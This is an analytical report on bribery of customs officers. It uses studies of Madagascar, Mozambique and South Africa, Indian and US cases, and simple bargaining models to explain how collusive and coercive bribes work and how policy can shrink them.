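# Bribery and capture of customs officers as the weak point of border enforcement

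## How goods clear customs and where an officer's judgement is worth money

Customs services control the goods that enter and leave a country. They collect import taxes, apply trade policy, compile trade statistics and keep out illegal or dangerous goods. *Revenue Administration*, a technical note for the International Monetary Fund (Montagnat-Rentier 2019), reports that taxes on trade often bring in around 40 percent of all tax revenue in low-income and fragile states. Rich countries depend on these taxes far less. In 2001, customs duties were 17 percent of import value in a sample of African countries and under 1 percent in developed ones, according to the World Bank's *Customs Modernization Handbook*.

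No customs service can examine every consignment closely, so enforcement depends on individual officers' judgements about what a consignment is, what it is worth and whether to open it. Their decisions determine whether goods may cross the border and at what charge, and some officers take money to decide wrongly. For *Bordering on corruption*, Widdowson interviewed officials and traders across Asia, Africa, the Pacific and the Middle East. He describes a deal that either side may propose, in which they reduce the declared value and share the duty saved. He adds that traders can change freight companies but cannot choose another customs service, because a country has only one.

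### One container from ship to gate

Suppose an importer pays $100,000, including freight and insurance, for a container of 5,000 pairs of shoes, on which import taxes come to 30 percent. The container lands at Toamasina, the main port of Madagascar. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) describes the port's clearance procedure step by step. The port is a fair model for many others because more than 100 countries have adopted the same clearance software, ASYCUDA.

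Customs learns of the container from the ship's manifest, the carrier's list of cargo. Some customs services want more information. The European Commission's *Customs Controls* describes an advance declaration that customs officers in the European Union use to assess risk before the goods arrive. At the quay, the port operator, which runs the terminal, unloads and weighs the container, so the operator knows the true weight even if the importer's papers give a different one.

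A customs broker, a private agent who deals with officials for importers, then normally files the declaration electronically. It states what the consignment contains, its quantity, its value and its origin. At this point only the importer and the foreign seller know for certain what price they agreed.

GasyNet, a private contractor, then gives each declaration a risk score from 1 to 9 and recommends an inspection channel. An inspector checks the documents in the yellow channel and also examines the cargo in the red channel, while goods in the blue channel are not inspected. USAID's *Risk Management Handbook* (2022) explains that such systems are meant to direct scarce inspectors to risky shipments and let low-risk ones pass after an automated check. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, notes that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also let customs pick consignments at random. At Toamasina,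 though, the inspector may change the recommended channel on her own judgement.

The software also assigns that inspector, and is meant to send each declaration to whichever inspector on duty has the fewest files pending. The port manager can override the assignment, for instance when an inspector fails to turn up, and did so for 6 percent of declarations in the years Chalendard and colleagues examined. The manager and the technical staff who run the software can therefore decide in advance who will judge a given container, and a broker with a preferred inspector would pay to influence that choice.

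The inspector then accepts or corrects the value, quantity, classification and origin on which the tax depends, records any fraud, and works out what the importer owes. If she opens the container, she may be the only official who sees the shoes, and her superiors then have little but her report to go on. The World Bank's *Corruption in Customs* notes that officers often do these checks alone, especially in small offices and on night and weekend shifts, and that even under the most modern procedure, officer and broker are face to face while they examine the goods.

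Finally the broker pays, customs releases the goods and the container leaves through the gate. An officer can sell a decision even at this stage. Widdowson found that in some countries importers who had paid the duty and received an automated clearance still had to negotiate with the officer at the cargo terminal. Customs can audit the importer's books afterwards, but Montagnat-Rentier warns that importers from the informal economy may have disappeared by then.

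### The duty and four ways to falsify it

For goods taxed by value, the calculation is short:

T = t(c, o) × p × q

Here q is the quantity, p the value of one unit, and t the combined rate of tax, which depends on the product's classification code c and, for customs duty, sometimes on its country of origin o. The shoes owe 0.30 × $20 × 5,000 = $30,000. Assume that half of the 30 percent is customs duty and half value-added tax (VAT), both charged on the same value. (Many countries charge VAT on the value plus the duty, which changes the sums a little.)

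An importer can misstate any of the four inputs. The table shows one example of each, with each method's share of Madagascar's customs fraud records, as Chalendard and colleagues report.

| False statement | What the declaration says | Tax charged | Saving | Share of recorded fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $12 a pair instead of $20 | $18,000 | $12,000 | 67.2% |
| Quantity | 3,500 pairs instead of 5,000 | $21,000 | $9,000 | 27.4% |
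| Classification | A product code with 5% duty instead of 15% | $20,000 | $10,000 | 4.9% |
| Origin | A country whose goods enter free of duty | $15,000 | $15,000 | 0.5% |

An importer can also combine them. Declaring 3,500 pairs at $12 brings the tax down to $12,600.

Undervaluation, or declaring goods at less than their true value, probably leads the list because opening the box does not expose it. An inspector can count pairs of shoes, check their declared weight against the terminal's scale, and see that they are not some lower-taxed product, but she cannot see their price. She could look up a market quotation for sugar or wheat, but clothing and other differentiated goods have no standard price. *Corruption and firm behavior* (Sequeira and Djankov, 2014) uses this distinction in its study of bribery at African ports.

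The law adds to the inspector's discretion. WTO rules require customs to start from the price the buyer paid or will pay. An officer who doubts that price must ask the importer for an explanation, give him a reasonable chance to respond, and explain her grounds before she uses another valuation method. A gap between the declared price and the usual one calls for a check but, as Montagnat-Rentier stresses, proves nothing by itself. So an inspector who accepts $12 a pair has done nothing visibly wrong, since the importer might have found a bargain.

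The percentages in the table are a poor guide to the frauds that succeed, because they count fraud that inspectors chose to record. An inspector bribed to overlook a false certificate of origin will not record it.

Officials also take bribes for favours other than a low valuation. *Integrity in Customs* lists payments for ignoring cargo that appears on the manifest but on no declaration, for certifying exports that never took place, and for releasing goods in transit onto the home market. Each official oversees a large amount of tax. An average of 16 inspectors a year worked at Toamasina between 2015 and 2018, and each oversaw about $17 million a year, roughly what 570 containers like this one would owe.

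### Brokers, port operators and border posts

Brokers (called clearing agents in southern Africa) deal with nearly everyone else in this process on the importer's behalf. The World Customs Organization, the intergovernmental body for customs services, summarises its survey of 99 administrations in *Customs Brokers* (2016). Nine made brokers compulsory for all transactions, and another 14 did so with exceptions, such as household goods or postal items. Brokers were optional in 72, but in the 20 of these that had measured it, traders still used one 85 percent of the time on average.

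Governments make brokers compulsory to ease the process and help traders comply with the rules, according to the International Trade Centre's *Technical note on the WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement*, which adds that customs staff may simply feel more comfortable with professionals. A licensed broker also gives customs someone to hold responsible. At Toamasina, the broker answers for taxes and fines and can in principle lose the licence, although customs rarely suspends anyone. Of the administrations the WCO surveyed, 82 had never compared compliance between traders who use brokers and those who do not. Seven had made the comparison, and they reported no clear result. The International Trade Centre describes brokers as often part of vested interest groups that obstruct trade. Since February 2017, the WTO agreement has barred members from introducing new requirements to use brokers, but they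 may keep existing ones.

Brokers matter for bribery because they deal with the same officials week after week, while an importer may appear only occasionally. Chalendard and colleagues counted an average of 46 brokers at Toamasina in a half-year, leaving out the smallest. Many had worked in customs or hired people who had, and they mixed socially with the inspectors. Some charged a fixed price per container, taxes included. If such a broker charges the shoe importer $32,000 and declares honestly, he keeps $2,000. If an inspector accepts a value of $12 a pair, the broker keeps $14,000 minus whatever he pays the inspector, and the importer doesn't have to know about it.

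The port operator's staff have fewer opportunities to take bribes than customs officers do. Sequeira and Djankov explain that port staff move and guard cargo, assign forklifts and set the temperature of refrigerated containers, sometimes without knowing what a shipment is worth or who owns it. A customs officer can see both. She can also threaten a physical inspection that holds the goods for up to four days, or query papers that are in order, so she can extort money even from an importer who has declared honestly.

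Border-post officers matter most for goods in transit. Cargo for South Africa that lands at Maputo, in Mozambique, crosses about 83 kilometres of Mozambican territory and owes Mozambique no duty. The importer's agent instead lodges a refundable bond, and recovers it once the border post has supplied evidence that the goods left the country. The officer there is the one who knows whether the truck crossed. If he certifies the exit of goods that stayed in Mozambique, the state loses all the tax due on them. In other respects he is in a weaker position than his colleagues at the port, because they have already assessed the cargo and a crowded border post has no room to hold trucks for long.

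### Paying, avoiding and bribing

An importer who owes duty can pay it, smuggle the goods around the border post, or bribe an officer to let them through. This report tests the claim that bribery is often the cheapest option, because the goods take the lawful route and get valid papers, and that this makes bribable officials the weak point of border enforcement.

Declaring the shoes honestly costs $30,000 in tax. Undervaluing them with an inspector's consent costs $18,000 in tax, plus the bribe and the expected penalty, so it is cheaper if those two total less than $12,000. Smuggling saves the entire $30,000 but risks the goods. With a one in five chance of seizure, the importer loses $20,000 on average, in addition to transport costs, and must then sell the shoes without customs papers. The bribed consignment travels by ordinary road with a genuine release note and a receipt for tax paid.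 Widdowson describes intermediaries who give the importer a single receipt covering duty, bribe and commission, which he then uses in his tax accounts.

These sums depend on the goods and the terrain. Small, valuable goods near a long, empty land border may well be cheaper to smuggle, whereas a 20-foot container on a quay has few other ways out. Montagnat-Rentier does mention an East African port from which several hundred containers had disappeared without declaration or payment, but it is hard to imagine that happening without help from inside.

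Several findings would count against the claim that corrupt officers are the weak point of border enforcement. If false declarations usually got through because inspectors lacked the time or price data to challenge them, importers would have no need to bribe. Governments should then spend on information before they tackle corruption. Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) tested part of this in Madagascar and concluded that better information curbs fraud but that corruption seems to blunt its effect, which suggests that both problems exist there. The claim would also fail if most untaxed goods bypassed border posts, or if most bribes were paid on top of the full duty, since officials would then be extorting money from traders without helping them evade duty. Finally, it would fail if importers could switch to another method at little extra cost when governments made bribery harder, because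 bribing an officer would then be only one of several cheap ways to get goods past customs.

### Evidence on payments that both sides hide

When a bribe saves the importer money and earns the officer money, neither has a reason to report it. The OECD background paper *Fighting the Hidden Tariff* (2016) notes that firms also fear legal liability if they admit to paying, and that the full cost to business is difficult to quantify. National estimates like the ones it cites deserve little weight. They put the yearly loss of customs revenue to corruption at $23 million in South Africa and $38 million in Lesotho, which has a tiny fraction of South Africa's trade.

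Better evidence comes from observed payments, traces in administrative data and criminal cases. To observe payments, Sequeira and Djankov had clearing agents record the bribes on a random sample of 1,300 shipments through Maputo and the South African port of Durban. To test the records, they sent observers dressed as ordinary clerks to shadow some of the agents. Agents reported about 15 percent fewer bribes when shadowed, and the observers thought their presence had stopped some deals, so even direct observation probably misses some bribes.

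Administrative data avoid that problem, because officials create them in the course of their work. Researchers can use them to find indirect evidence of bribery, though not the payments themselves. They can compare declared weights with the terminal's scale readings, or look for brokers who meet the same inspector far more often than chance would predict. They can also compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports, a method known as mirror statistics, although Montagnat-Rentier cautions that the two can differ for reasons other than false declaration.

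Wiretaps, ledgers and testimony in criminal cases sometimes reveal who paid whom and for which decision. In Guatemala in 2015, such evidence led investigators from customs fraud to the president. But prosecutors see only the schemes that somebody exposed, so their cases can show how a bribe works but are little help in estimating how often bribes are paid.

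## Shared savings and extortion: bribes at Maputo, Durban and land borders

Some importers bribe customs officers to reduce their duty, which deprives the state of revenue and undermines border enforcement. Others pay the full duty but must also bribe an officer to release their goods, which makes trade more expensive, though the state still receives the duty it is owed. One can therefore tell little about how well a border works from a high rate of bribery without knowing what the bribes bought.

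### Collusive and coercive bribes

Sequeira and Djankov classify a bribe by its effect on the importer's costs. A collusive bribe lowers the importer's total cost, because he and the official share a saving, usually from unpaid duty. A coercive bribe raises that cost, because the official extorts the bribe on top of what the importer lawfully owes. In 1993, the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had instead distinguished corruption with theft, in which the official deprives the state of money, from corruption without theft, in which the state still gets its due.

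A bribe for speed shows how the two classifications differ. Suppose the importer of the shoes owes $30,000 in tax and pays an officer $200 to move his container to the front of the queue. This lets him avoid $500 in storage charges and lost sales, so he is $300 better off and the bribe is collusive. But the treasury still receives its $30,000, so there is no theft. The table compares this bribe with two others, using invented amounts.

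| What the officer sells | Tax paid | Bribe | Importer's total cost | Loss to the treasury | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A declared value of $12 a pair instead of $20 | $18,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 lower | $12,000 | Collusive, with theft |
| A place at the front of the queue | $30,000 | $200 | $300 lower | None | Collusive, without theft |
| Release of goods that have met every requirement | $30,000 | $500 | $500 higher | None | Coercive, without theft |

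Whether a payment for speed is collusive depends on why there is a queue. If the officer works slowly so that importers will pay her to hurry, the bribe is coercive, because she already owed them the service. A broker may not know whether the officer is delaying on purpose. Sequeira and Djankov relied on brokers to report whether each bribe had raised or lowered their client's costs, so some payments for speed may be in the wrong category.

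The type of bribe also affects whether firms will help a government stop it. Sequeira (2014), in *Doing business with corruption*, notes that governments can hardly rely on firms to enforce anti-corruption measures if those firms save large sums by evading tariffs. But an importer who must pay an extra $500 and gets nothing in return has good reason to complain.

### Bribes on 1,300 shipments

To measure both types, Sequeira and Djankov recruited eight established brokers at Maputo and Durban. They first asked freight forwarders about each registered broker's reputation for corruption, grouped the brokers by reputation, size and years in business, and drew names at random from each group. The eight brokers tracked every third shipment on their weekly lists and recorded the cargo, the client, the expected storage costs and any bribe, including who received it and why. Over 90 percent of the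 1,300 shipments were imports. Four brokers at the border post between Mozambique and South Africa recorded another 50 shipments in the same way.

To learn how firms responded, the researchers also surveyed 240 firms in the area that both ports serve and asked 220 trucking companies about their prices and running costs. They checked the prices by posing as customers and requesting quotes from about 100 trucking firms.

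| | Maputo | Durban |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments on which brokers paid a bribe | 53% | 36% |
| Mean bribe | $275 | $95 |
| Mean bribe as a share of port costs, 20-foot container | 129% | 32% |
| Mean bribe as a share of total shipping costs | 14% | 4% |
| Main recipients | Customs officers (80%) | Document clerks (38.5%), dock security staff (24%) |

The paper also gives a figure of 34 percent for the share of Durban shipments that involved a bribe. The average bribe in Maputo more than doubled what a firm paid to use the port.

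Tariff evasion was the most common reason for a bribe in Maputo, but it accounted for only 41 percent of bribes. If 53 percent of shipments involved a bribe, then roughly one tracked shipment in five avoided some duty through bribery. The revenue loss was still serious. Sequeira and Djankov estimate that it was equivalent to cutting Mozambique's average tariff by five percentage points, and the bribes often came to only 0.2 percent of the duty. Counting every bribe in Maputo as evasion would more than double the estimate of how many shipments involved evasion, and the error would be much larger in Durban.

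Evasion in Maputo seems to have worked mainly through false quantities. If officers had mostly been accepting low values, goods without a standard price should have been more likely to attract a bribe, but they were not reliably so. The gap between South African and Mozambican trade records for 2006 to 2010 was also larger for quantities than for values. At Toamasina, by contrast, most of the fraud that inspectors recorded concerned value. Bribery may explain the difference. An honest inspector can discover 1,500 undeclared pairs of shoes by counting, so understating the quantity is less risky if the inspector has already agreed not to count.

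### The transit bond

Officers in Maputo used the same tariff code to sell evasion to Mozambican importers and to extort money from South African ones. Goods for buyers in Mozambique owed Mozambican duty, and an officer could offer to reduce it. Goods bound for South Africa owed duty only when they arrived there, so an officer in Maputo had no tax saving to sell. She did have power over the transit bond, the refundable deposit that protects Mozambique's revenue if the goods never leave the country. The procedure had four steps:

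1. The broker submitted the shipment's papers to customs in Maputo, including its value and quantity.
2. The officer worked out the duty that the goods would owe if they stayed in Mozambique, and set the bond at that amount.
3. The broker lodged the bond in cash or by cheque, and a truck took the cargo to the border.
4. After the cargo entered South Africa, the broker applied for a refund, and customs returned the money, on average within ten working days.

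Suppose the shoes are on their way to Johannesburg and Mozambique's tariff on shoes is 20 percent. The bond on $100,000 of shoes is $20,000. If the officer claims that the shoes are worth $30 a pair rather than the declared $20, the bond rises to $30,000, and the broker must find another $10,000 while the container waits. The importer will get this money back, so he should lose only the use of it for a few weeks. But the broker may not have $10,000 available, and when he asks the importer for it, the importer cannot easily tell whether the officer made the demand or the broker invented it. The broker can instead get the container moving with a bribe of a few hundred dollars.

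The brokers in the study said customs officers often tried to reclassify or revalue high-tariff cargo for this purpose. South African firms said they did not learn the exact bond until their cargo reached the port or border. They did not see the bond itself as a major obstacle, which suggests that a predictable deposit would have troubled them much less than one an officer could raise at will.

The bribe data fit this account. In a combined sample of 655 shipments, a high Mozambican or South African tariff barely changed the chance of a bribe in Durban. In Maputo, it raised the chance of a bribe by about 20 percentage points more than in Durban. When the tariff was high, an officer in Maputo could forgive more duty if the buyer was Mozambican, or threaten a larger bond if the buyer was South African.

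### Who could take bribes at each port

Brokers in Maputo had to submit their papers in person, so they routinely met customs officers. In Durban they filed online before the cargo arrived and had little direct contact with customs. Sequeira and Djankov argue that this is why bribes in Maputo went mainly to customs officers, who could change a tax bill, while bribes in Durban went mainly to port staff, who could not.

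Port staff in Durban extracted bribes by threatening to make importers pay for storage. Cargo could stay on the general docks free for three days, but staff would claim that the docks were congested and that they had to move a container to an expensive depot. Neither the broker nor the importer could check this. Brokers usually paid the bribe before the three free days had run out, so these bribes were coercive. A shipment with twice the average expected storage cost was 30 percent more likely to involve a bribe, although the effect weakened and then reversed as storage costs rose further. The same threat would not have worked in Maputo, where storage was free for 21 days and clearance took eight days on average.

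Differences in pay do not explain why bribes were larger in Maputo. After adjusting for prices, Sequeira and Djankov put the monthly wage at $692 for a customs officer in Maputo and $699 for a port operator in Durban. Customs officers were also among the best-paid public employees in Mozambique.

LSE's *Investigating and tackling corruption in African ports* credits Durban's online system with a significant reduction in corruption. The evidence for this is limited because the study did not measure bribery in Durban before the system existed. Durban and Maputo also differed in who managed the docks, how strong the unions were and how long officials stayed in one post, so comparing the two ports cannot isolate the effect of online filing. After Sequeira presented her findings to senior customs officials in September 2010, Mozambique's government acted on them by speeding up work on an electronic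 filing system, which it launched at Maputo in 2012. LSE's account contains no later measurement of bribes there.

Familiarity probably makes bribery easier, but people who barely know each other can also manage it. Brokers and inspectors knew one another well at Toamasina. When Sequeira and Djankov asked brokers in Maputo about 94 shipments, they found that the brokers dealt frequently with the same official in fewer than 20 percent of them, yet bribery was common. The researchers suggest that the tariff partly substitutes for a relationship, since it shows an officer roughly how much an importer would gain from evasion. Once the two have made a deal, neither can safely report the other because both have broken the law.

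### The long way round to Durban

A South African firm pays South African duty whichever port it uses, so Mozambique's tariff on its goods should not affect its choice of port unless officers in Maputo use that tariff to demand bribes. For their main test, Sequeira and Djankov therefore compared firms whose goods happened to carry high Mozambican tariffs with firms whose goods carried low ones, controlling for transport costs, urgency, cargo value and other differences.

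Firms with high-tariff goods were about 35 percentage points less likely to use Maputo than firms with low-tariff goods. The paper's headline figure, a 13 percent fall in the probability of using Maputo as the tariff rises from 2.5 to 20 percent, looks too low. The coefficient behind it, reported as the effect of the tariff's natural logarithm, implies a fall of about 29 percentage points. On average, firms exposed to coercive bribes were willing to send goods an extra 319 kilometres to avoid them.

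Nelspruit, in north-eastern South Africa, is 171 kilometres from Maputo and 992 from Durban. A firm there would spend about $1,000 more to bring a full 20-foot container through Durban than through Maputo, which is between three and four times the average bribe in Maputo. Sequeira and Djankov describe this ratio as an average in one passage, but in another they describe a detour costing three times the bribe as the most extreme case. In areas where road transport to Maputo cost 57 percent less than to Durban, 46 percent of the South African firms still used Durban, and about three-quarters of those firms shipped perishable or urgent goods.

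Sequeira and Djankov think that firms would pay $1,000 to avoid a $275 bribe because they disliked the uncertainty. Bribes per ton varied far more in Maputo, where the standard deviation was 3.6 times the mean, than in Durban, where it was 1.5 times the mean. Firms said in the survey that they accepted higher transport costs to escape this unpredictability. Sequeira and Djankov add that even slight risk aversion would make a firm choose Durban when the two routes cost the same on average. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a firm would pay several times the bribe to avoid it.

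A simpler explanation is that, besides the bribe, firms using Maputo risked a larger bond, a delay while their broker looked for cash, and a dispute with the broker over where the money had gone. Those risks would be especially unwelcome to a firm shipping perishable food. This explanation still depends on uncertainty, but it does not require firms to have an extreme dislike of unpredictable bribes. The researchers acknowledge that they could not firmly establish the reason.

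It is also odd that officers in Maputo did not demand smaller bribes from South African firms, since those firms could take their business elsewhere. Sequeira and Djankov offer two possible reasons, neither of which they could test. Officers who might move to another post within weeks had little reason to care whether a firm came back. Charging different bribes for local and transit cargo might also have raised the risk of exposure, since the same brokers could handle both.

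Firms that kept using Maputo may have paid more for trucking because other firms left. Trucking companies spent about the same to run a truck on either route but charged around 70 percent more per ton-kilometre on the road to Maputo. With fewer imports coming through the port, trucks that delivered exports there often had no load for the return journey. Sequeira and Djankov do not attribute the whole price difference to corruption. Their port-choice estimates already include the higher trucking prices, so if corruption caused some of the difference, the estimates understate its total effect.

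Collusive bribes would presumably do the opposite and attract trade to a corrupt port. The study could not test this directly, because the Mozambican firms that paid bribes to evade duties in Maputo had no other port to use.

### How reliable the figures are

Because brokers might have lied about the bribes, the researchers sent observers to shadow some of them. The experiment covered 800 shipments, and brokers were randomly assigned to periods with and without an observer. When observed, they reported 15 percent fewer bribes, and smaller ones. The gap was narrower for bribes paid to evade tariffs. Sequeira and Djankov suggest that officials may have felt less embarrassed about a deal that benefited both sides. Since the observers seemed to have prevented some bribes, the researchers used the brokers' own reports in their analysis.

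Some brokers may instead have exaggerated bribes in their reports to the researchers. Brokers pass the cost of bribes on to their clients, so a dishonest broker has a reason to invent or inflate them. Such exaggeration would also make the reported figures fall when an observer was present, and the gap would again be smaller for tariff evasion, because the client can compare the bribe with the duty he saved. The observers' impressions favour the first explanation, and brokers knew from the start that someone might monitor them, but the true rate of bribery could still be somewhat lower than the reported one.

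The port-choice result probably does not reflect firms choosing their location or products with bribes in mind. Maputo reopened to international traffic only in 2004, after years of civil war, and the analysis covers only firms founded at least two years earlier. The result barely changed when Sequeira and Djankov kept only firms founded at least 11 years before the reopening. High-tariff goods also do not seem to have suited Durban for some other reason, since Mozambican tariffs were almost uncorrelated with South African ones and had little relation to the size or value of shipments.

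A reluctance to use a foreign port and cross a border does not seem to explain why South African firms avoided Maputo, because firms with low-tariff goods avoided it less often. Firms also rated the two ports similarly, at 3.4 out of 5 for Maputo and 3.7 for Durban, and customs clearance typically took four days at each. Trucks had to wait at the border, but they lost more time to congestion at Durban.

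The small sample is a more serious concern. The main port-choice estimates use only 76 or 77 firms, and the version with older firms uses 62. The tariff effect is statistically significant at the 5 percent level when goods are split into high and low tariffs, but only at the 10 percent level when the tariff rate itself is used. It is reasonable to believe that extortion drove some firms away from Maputo, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

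### Bribes further along the road

A truck from Maputo to South Africa had to pass another set of Mozambican customs officers at the border. The average bribe there was about $14, or 5 percent of the average at the port. One might expect the border officers to demand more, because by then the importer had already paid for shipping, port charges and perhaps a bribe, and would lose all of it if the truck could not cross.

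The border officers had little power to extort bribes because the bond was already set and there was little room to hold trucks. They could still question the bond papers or order a lengthy inspection, which would delay both the cargo and the refund, and bribes there rose with the Mozambican tariff. South African officers across the border had even less power, because they had received the documents online and had no say over the bond. The sample of 50 shipments is too small to compare transit cargo with goods for Mozambique, but it suggests that an officer's power to extort depends on what she can withhold, and that being last on the route adds little to that power if she can delay a shipment by only a few hours.

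Where every official on a road can stop a truck, their number matters too. Suppose that 100 trucks a month would use a road free of bribes, and that one truck stops coming for each dollar that officials demand per trip. A single official who controlled the whole road would earn most by charging $50, which would leave 50 trucks and bring in $2,500. Now put two officials in charge of separate checkpoints. If each charges b and expects the other to charge b′, he earns

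b × (100 − b − b′),

which is highest when b = (100 − b′)/2. Both therefore charge about $33. Truckers pay $67 in total, only 33 of them still use the road, and the two officials together earn about $2,200. Each ignores the trade that his demand costs the other, so truckers pay more and the officials earn less. With n independent checkpoints the total bribe is 100n/(n + 1) dollars, which rises towards the point where nobody uses the road.

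In a 2009 study of truckers in Aceh, Indonesia, Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron traced the size of coercive bribes at road posts to the structure of local markets for corruption, as Sequeira and Djankov summarise it. Truckers in southern Africa also paid roadside bribes, which were on average about half the size of bribes at the ports. But they were about equally likely to pay them on the way to Maputo as to Durban, so roadside bribes cannot explain why firms preferred Durban.

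### Seized goods at Champhai

Whether a bribe left the importer better or worse off is fairly clear in the cases so far, but in an investigation on the border between India and Myanmar, the answer can depend on what the bribe is compared with. The Sentinel's *CBI Books Retired Superintendent, Two Inspectors for Bribery in Mizoram Customs Case* (2026) reports that India's Central Bureau of Investigation opened a case on 3 February 2026 against three customs officials who had served at Champhai, a border town in the state of Mizoram. The bureau alleges that in 2022 and 2023 they detained areca nuts, cigarettes and other smuggled goods without preparing the mandatory documents, demanded bribes, and released the goods after receiving more than 3.5 million rupees in several payments. Opening a case does not prove these allegations.

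A bribe is collusive if it leaves the importer better off than honest enforcement would have, and coercive if it leaves him worse off, regardless of who first asked for money. If the allegations are true, the officials behaved like extortionists, holding goods and demanding money for their return. A smuggler whom they stopped was worse off than if he had slipped past unnoticed, but he had no legal right to escape detection. He would have lost the goods if the officials had done their job, so the bribe saved him money and counts as collusive. The same demand on a trader with lawful goods would be coercive.

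The missing documents would have helped the officials in either case, because an officer has to account for seized goods only once she records them, and without a record her superior has nothing to check. Even a record may not prevent losses. Hindustan Times' *Mizoram*, an agency report on the same case, adds that a later inspection of the warehouses found seized goods worth over 14.2 million rupees missing.

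The case also shows that smuggling and bribery can go together. A smuggler who avoids the official crossing may still run into a patrol and fall back on a bribe to recover his goods.

### Soil in the grain trains

*Agricultural Company to Pay Over $10M to Resolve Foreign Bribery Case*, a US Justice Department press release of July 2026, describes bribery on the US-Mexico border that involved no evasion of duty. Between 2013 and 2019 the Scoular Company, an agricultural supplier in Nebraska, relied on customs brokers to get its trains of corn and other products into Mexico. Mexican law required officials to inspect the trains for soil and other impurities. When inspectors found any, brokers paid them about $2,000 a train to let it through. Scoular authorised over $400,000 in bribes and avoided more than $6.5 million in fees and other costs.

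The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) identifies the officials as agricultural inspectors, but like customs officers they decided whether goods could cross. Compliance Podcast Network's *The Scoular DPA* summarises the facts Scoular admitted in its agreement with prosecutors. Inspections became stricter around 2013, and inspectors found soil more often. A contaminated train could face delay, fumigation and charges for keeping the railcars waiting. In June 2013 a broker, Carlos Leopoldo Alvelais, offered to remove any risk of an adverse finding in return for a fee on every train. Scoular later made similar arrangements with two other brokers.

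These bribes were collusive, because Scoular saved about $15 for every dollar it paid. In Shleifer and Vishny's terms, most of them involved no theft, since much of the saving came from avoiding delays and treatment, and the Mexican treasury had no claim to that money. The shoe importer's $200 bribe for a place in the queue is in the same category, but it only delays other people's containers. Soil can carry pests and plant diseases, so a bribed inspector may expose a whole region's farms to them. Lost revenue is therefore a poor measure of corruption where customs officers also have to keep out dangerous goods.

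Alvelais's offer to charge for every train is harder to classify. The fee would have raised Scoular's costs on a clean train, which should have passed without payment. But over a year of shipments, it would have worked like an insurance premium against fumigation and delay. South African firms paid for a longer journey because they could not predict what would happen at Maputo, and Scoular paid inspectors for much the same reason.

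The brokers billed the bribes to Scoular as reinspection fees, which made them look like an ordinary cost of trade. Panalpina, a freight company that US authorities prosecuted in 2010 over at least $27 million in bribes, had charged its clients for "local processing" and "special handling", according to Paul, Weiss. Scoular agreed to pay a penalty of about $9.8 million and forfeit another $414,351. This was more than it had saved, but it came seven years after the scheme ended. Alvelais was sentenced to 18 months in prison. The Justice Department says some of the money benefited people who helped operate a cartel, without Scoular's knowledge, but Paul, Weiss notes that the charging documents do not mention cartels.

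Compliance Podcast Network describes messages suggesting that even this well-established arrangement had limits. In October 2015 a Scoular employee reported that the usual procedure was not working because an inspector's supervisors were in town. In 2018 inspectors found pests in a shipment and turned down a larger bribe than they normally accepted for soil.

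## What a bribe costs and what it saves

An importer and an officer can agree on a collusive bribe only if the importer will pay at least the minimum the officer will accept. The most he will pay depends mainly on the duty he would save, and her minimum depends mainly on what she would lose if her superiors found out.

### The range of possible bribes

Suppose an importer wants to declare $100,000 of shoes at half their value. With import tax at 30 percent, this saves him $15,000. If there is a 5 percent chance that a later audit exposes him, and he would then have to repay the $15,000 plus a fine of the same amount, his expected penalty is 5 percent of $30,000, or $1,500. He would therefore be willing to pay a bribe of up to $13,500.

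The officer could lose her job rent, which is how much more her post is worth to her than the next best job she could get. If this comes to $50,000 over the rest of her career, and taking the bribe carries a 2 percent chance of dismissal, the bribe must be at least $1,000 to cover her expected loss. Her risk is lower than the importer's because an auditor who finds a false invoice has not shown that the officer knew about it.

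In general form, the two limits are:

Importer's maximum = S − a(S + F)

Officer's minimum = d(J + P)

S is the duty saved, F is the fine, and a is the chance that an audit exposes the importer. J is the officer's job rent, d is the chance that her superiors catch her, and P is her loss from any further punishment, such as prison, which is zero in this example. Any bribe between $1,000 and $13,500 leaves both the importer and the officer better off on average. If they shared the gain equally, the bribe would be $7,250.

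| Consignment | Tax rate | Duty saved | Importer's maximum | Officer's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 30% | $750 | $675 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | 30% | $15,000 | $13,500 | $1,000 |
| $200,000 | 30% | $30,000 | $27,000 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | 0% | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

Doubling the value of the consignment doubles the most the importer would pay but does not change the least the officer would accept, because she risks the same job either way. If the goods are worth less than about $7,400, the two cannot agree on a bribe. A larger fraud may attract more attention, but her risk on the $200,000 consignment would have to rise from 2 percent to 54 percent before her minimum exceeded what the importer would pay.

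A government can eliminate the range of acceptable bribes by raising the officer's minimum or lowering the importer's maximum. For the $100,000 container, it could raise the officer's risk of dismissal to 27 percent, or pay her more so that she would lose more if dismissed. If every investigation that caught one of them also caught the other, a risk of about 19 percent would be enough, since the importer's maximum would fall as the officer's minimum rose. The government could also cut the tax rate to 2.2 percent, which would lower the importer's maximum to $1,000, or to zero, which would leave him no duty to evade.

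### When Mozambique removed the duty

In 1996 Mozambique agreed with its neighbours to abolish its tariffs on South African goods by 2015. It made the largest cut in 2008, when the average tariff on these goods fell by about five percentage points, or 30 percent. Tariffs on the affected products, which had been as high as 20 percent, fell to zero, and other tariffs did not change. The government was following a timetable from the 1990s, so it probably did not choose the products in response to recent bribery or lobbying.

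*Corruption, trade costs, and gains from tariff liberalization* (Sequeira, 2016) tracks changes in bribes using brokers' records of over 1,000 shipments into Mozambique, gathered in much the same way as in Sequeira's study with Djankov.

| | 2007 | 2008 | 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments with a bribe | 80% | 26% | 16% |
| Main reason for paying | Tariff evasion (61%) | Congestion (59%) | Congestion (38%) |
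| Main recipient | Customs officers (97%) | Customs officers (84%) | Customs officers (72%) |
| Bribe as a share of duty saved, when paid for evasion | 7% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Average clearance time | 2.6 days | 2.6 days | 2.6 days |

The 80 percent figure for 2007 is well above the 53 percent that Sequeira and Djankov reported for Maputo. Part of the difference may be because the later study covers only imports into Mozambique, on which officers could waive duty, and includes some that came through the land border.

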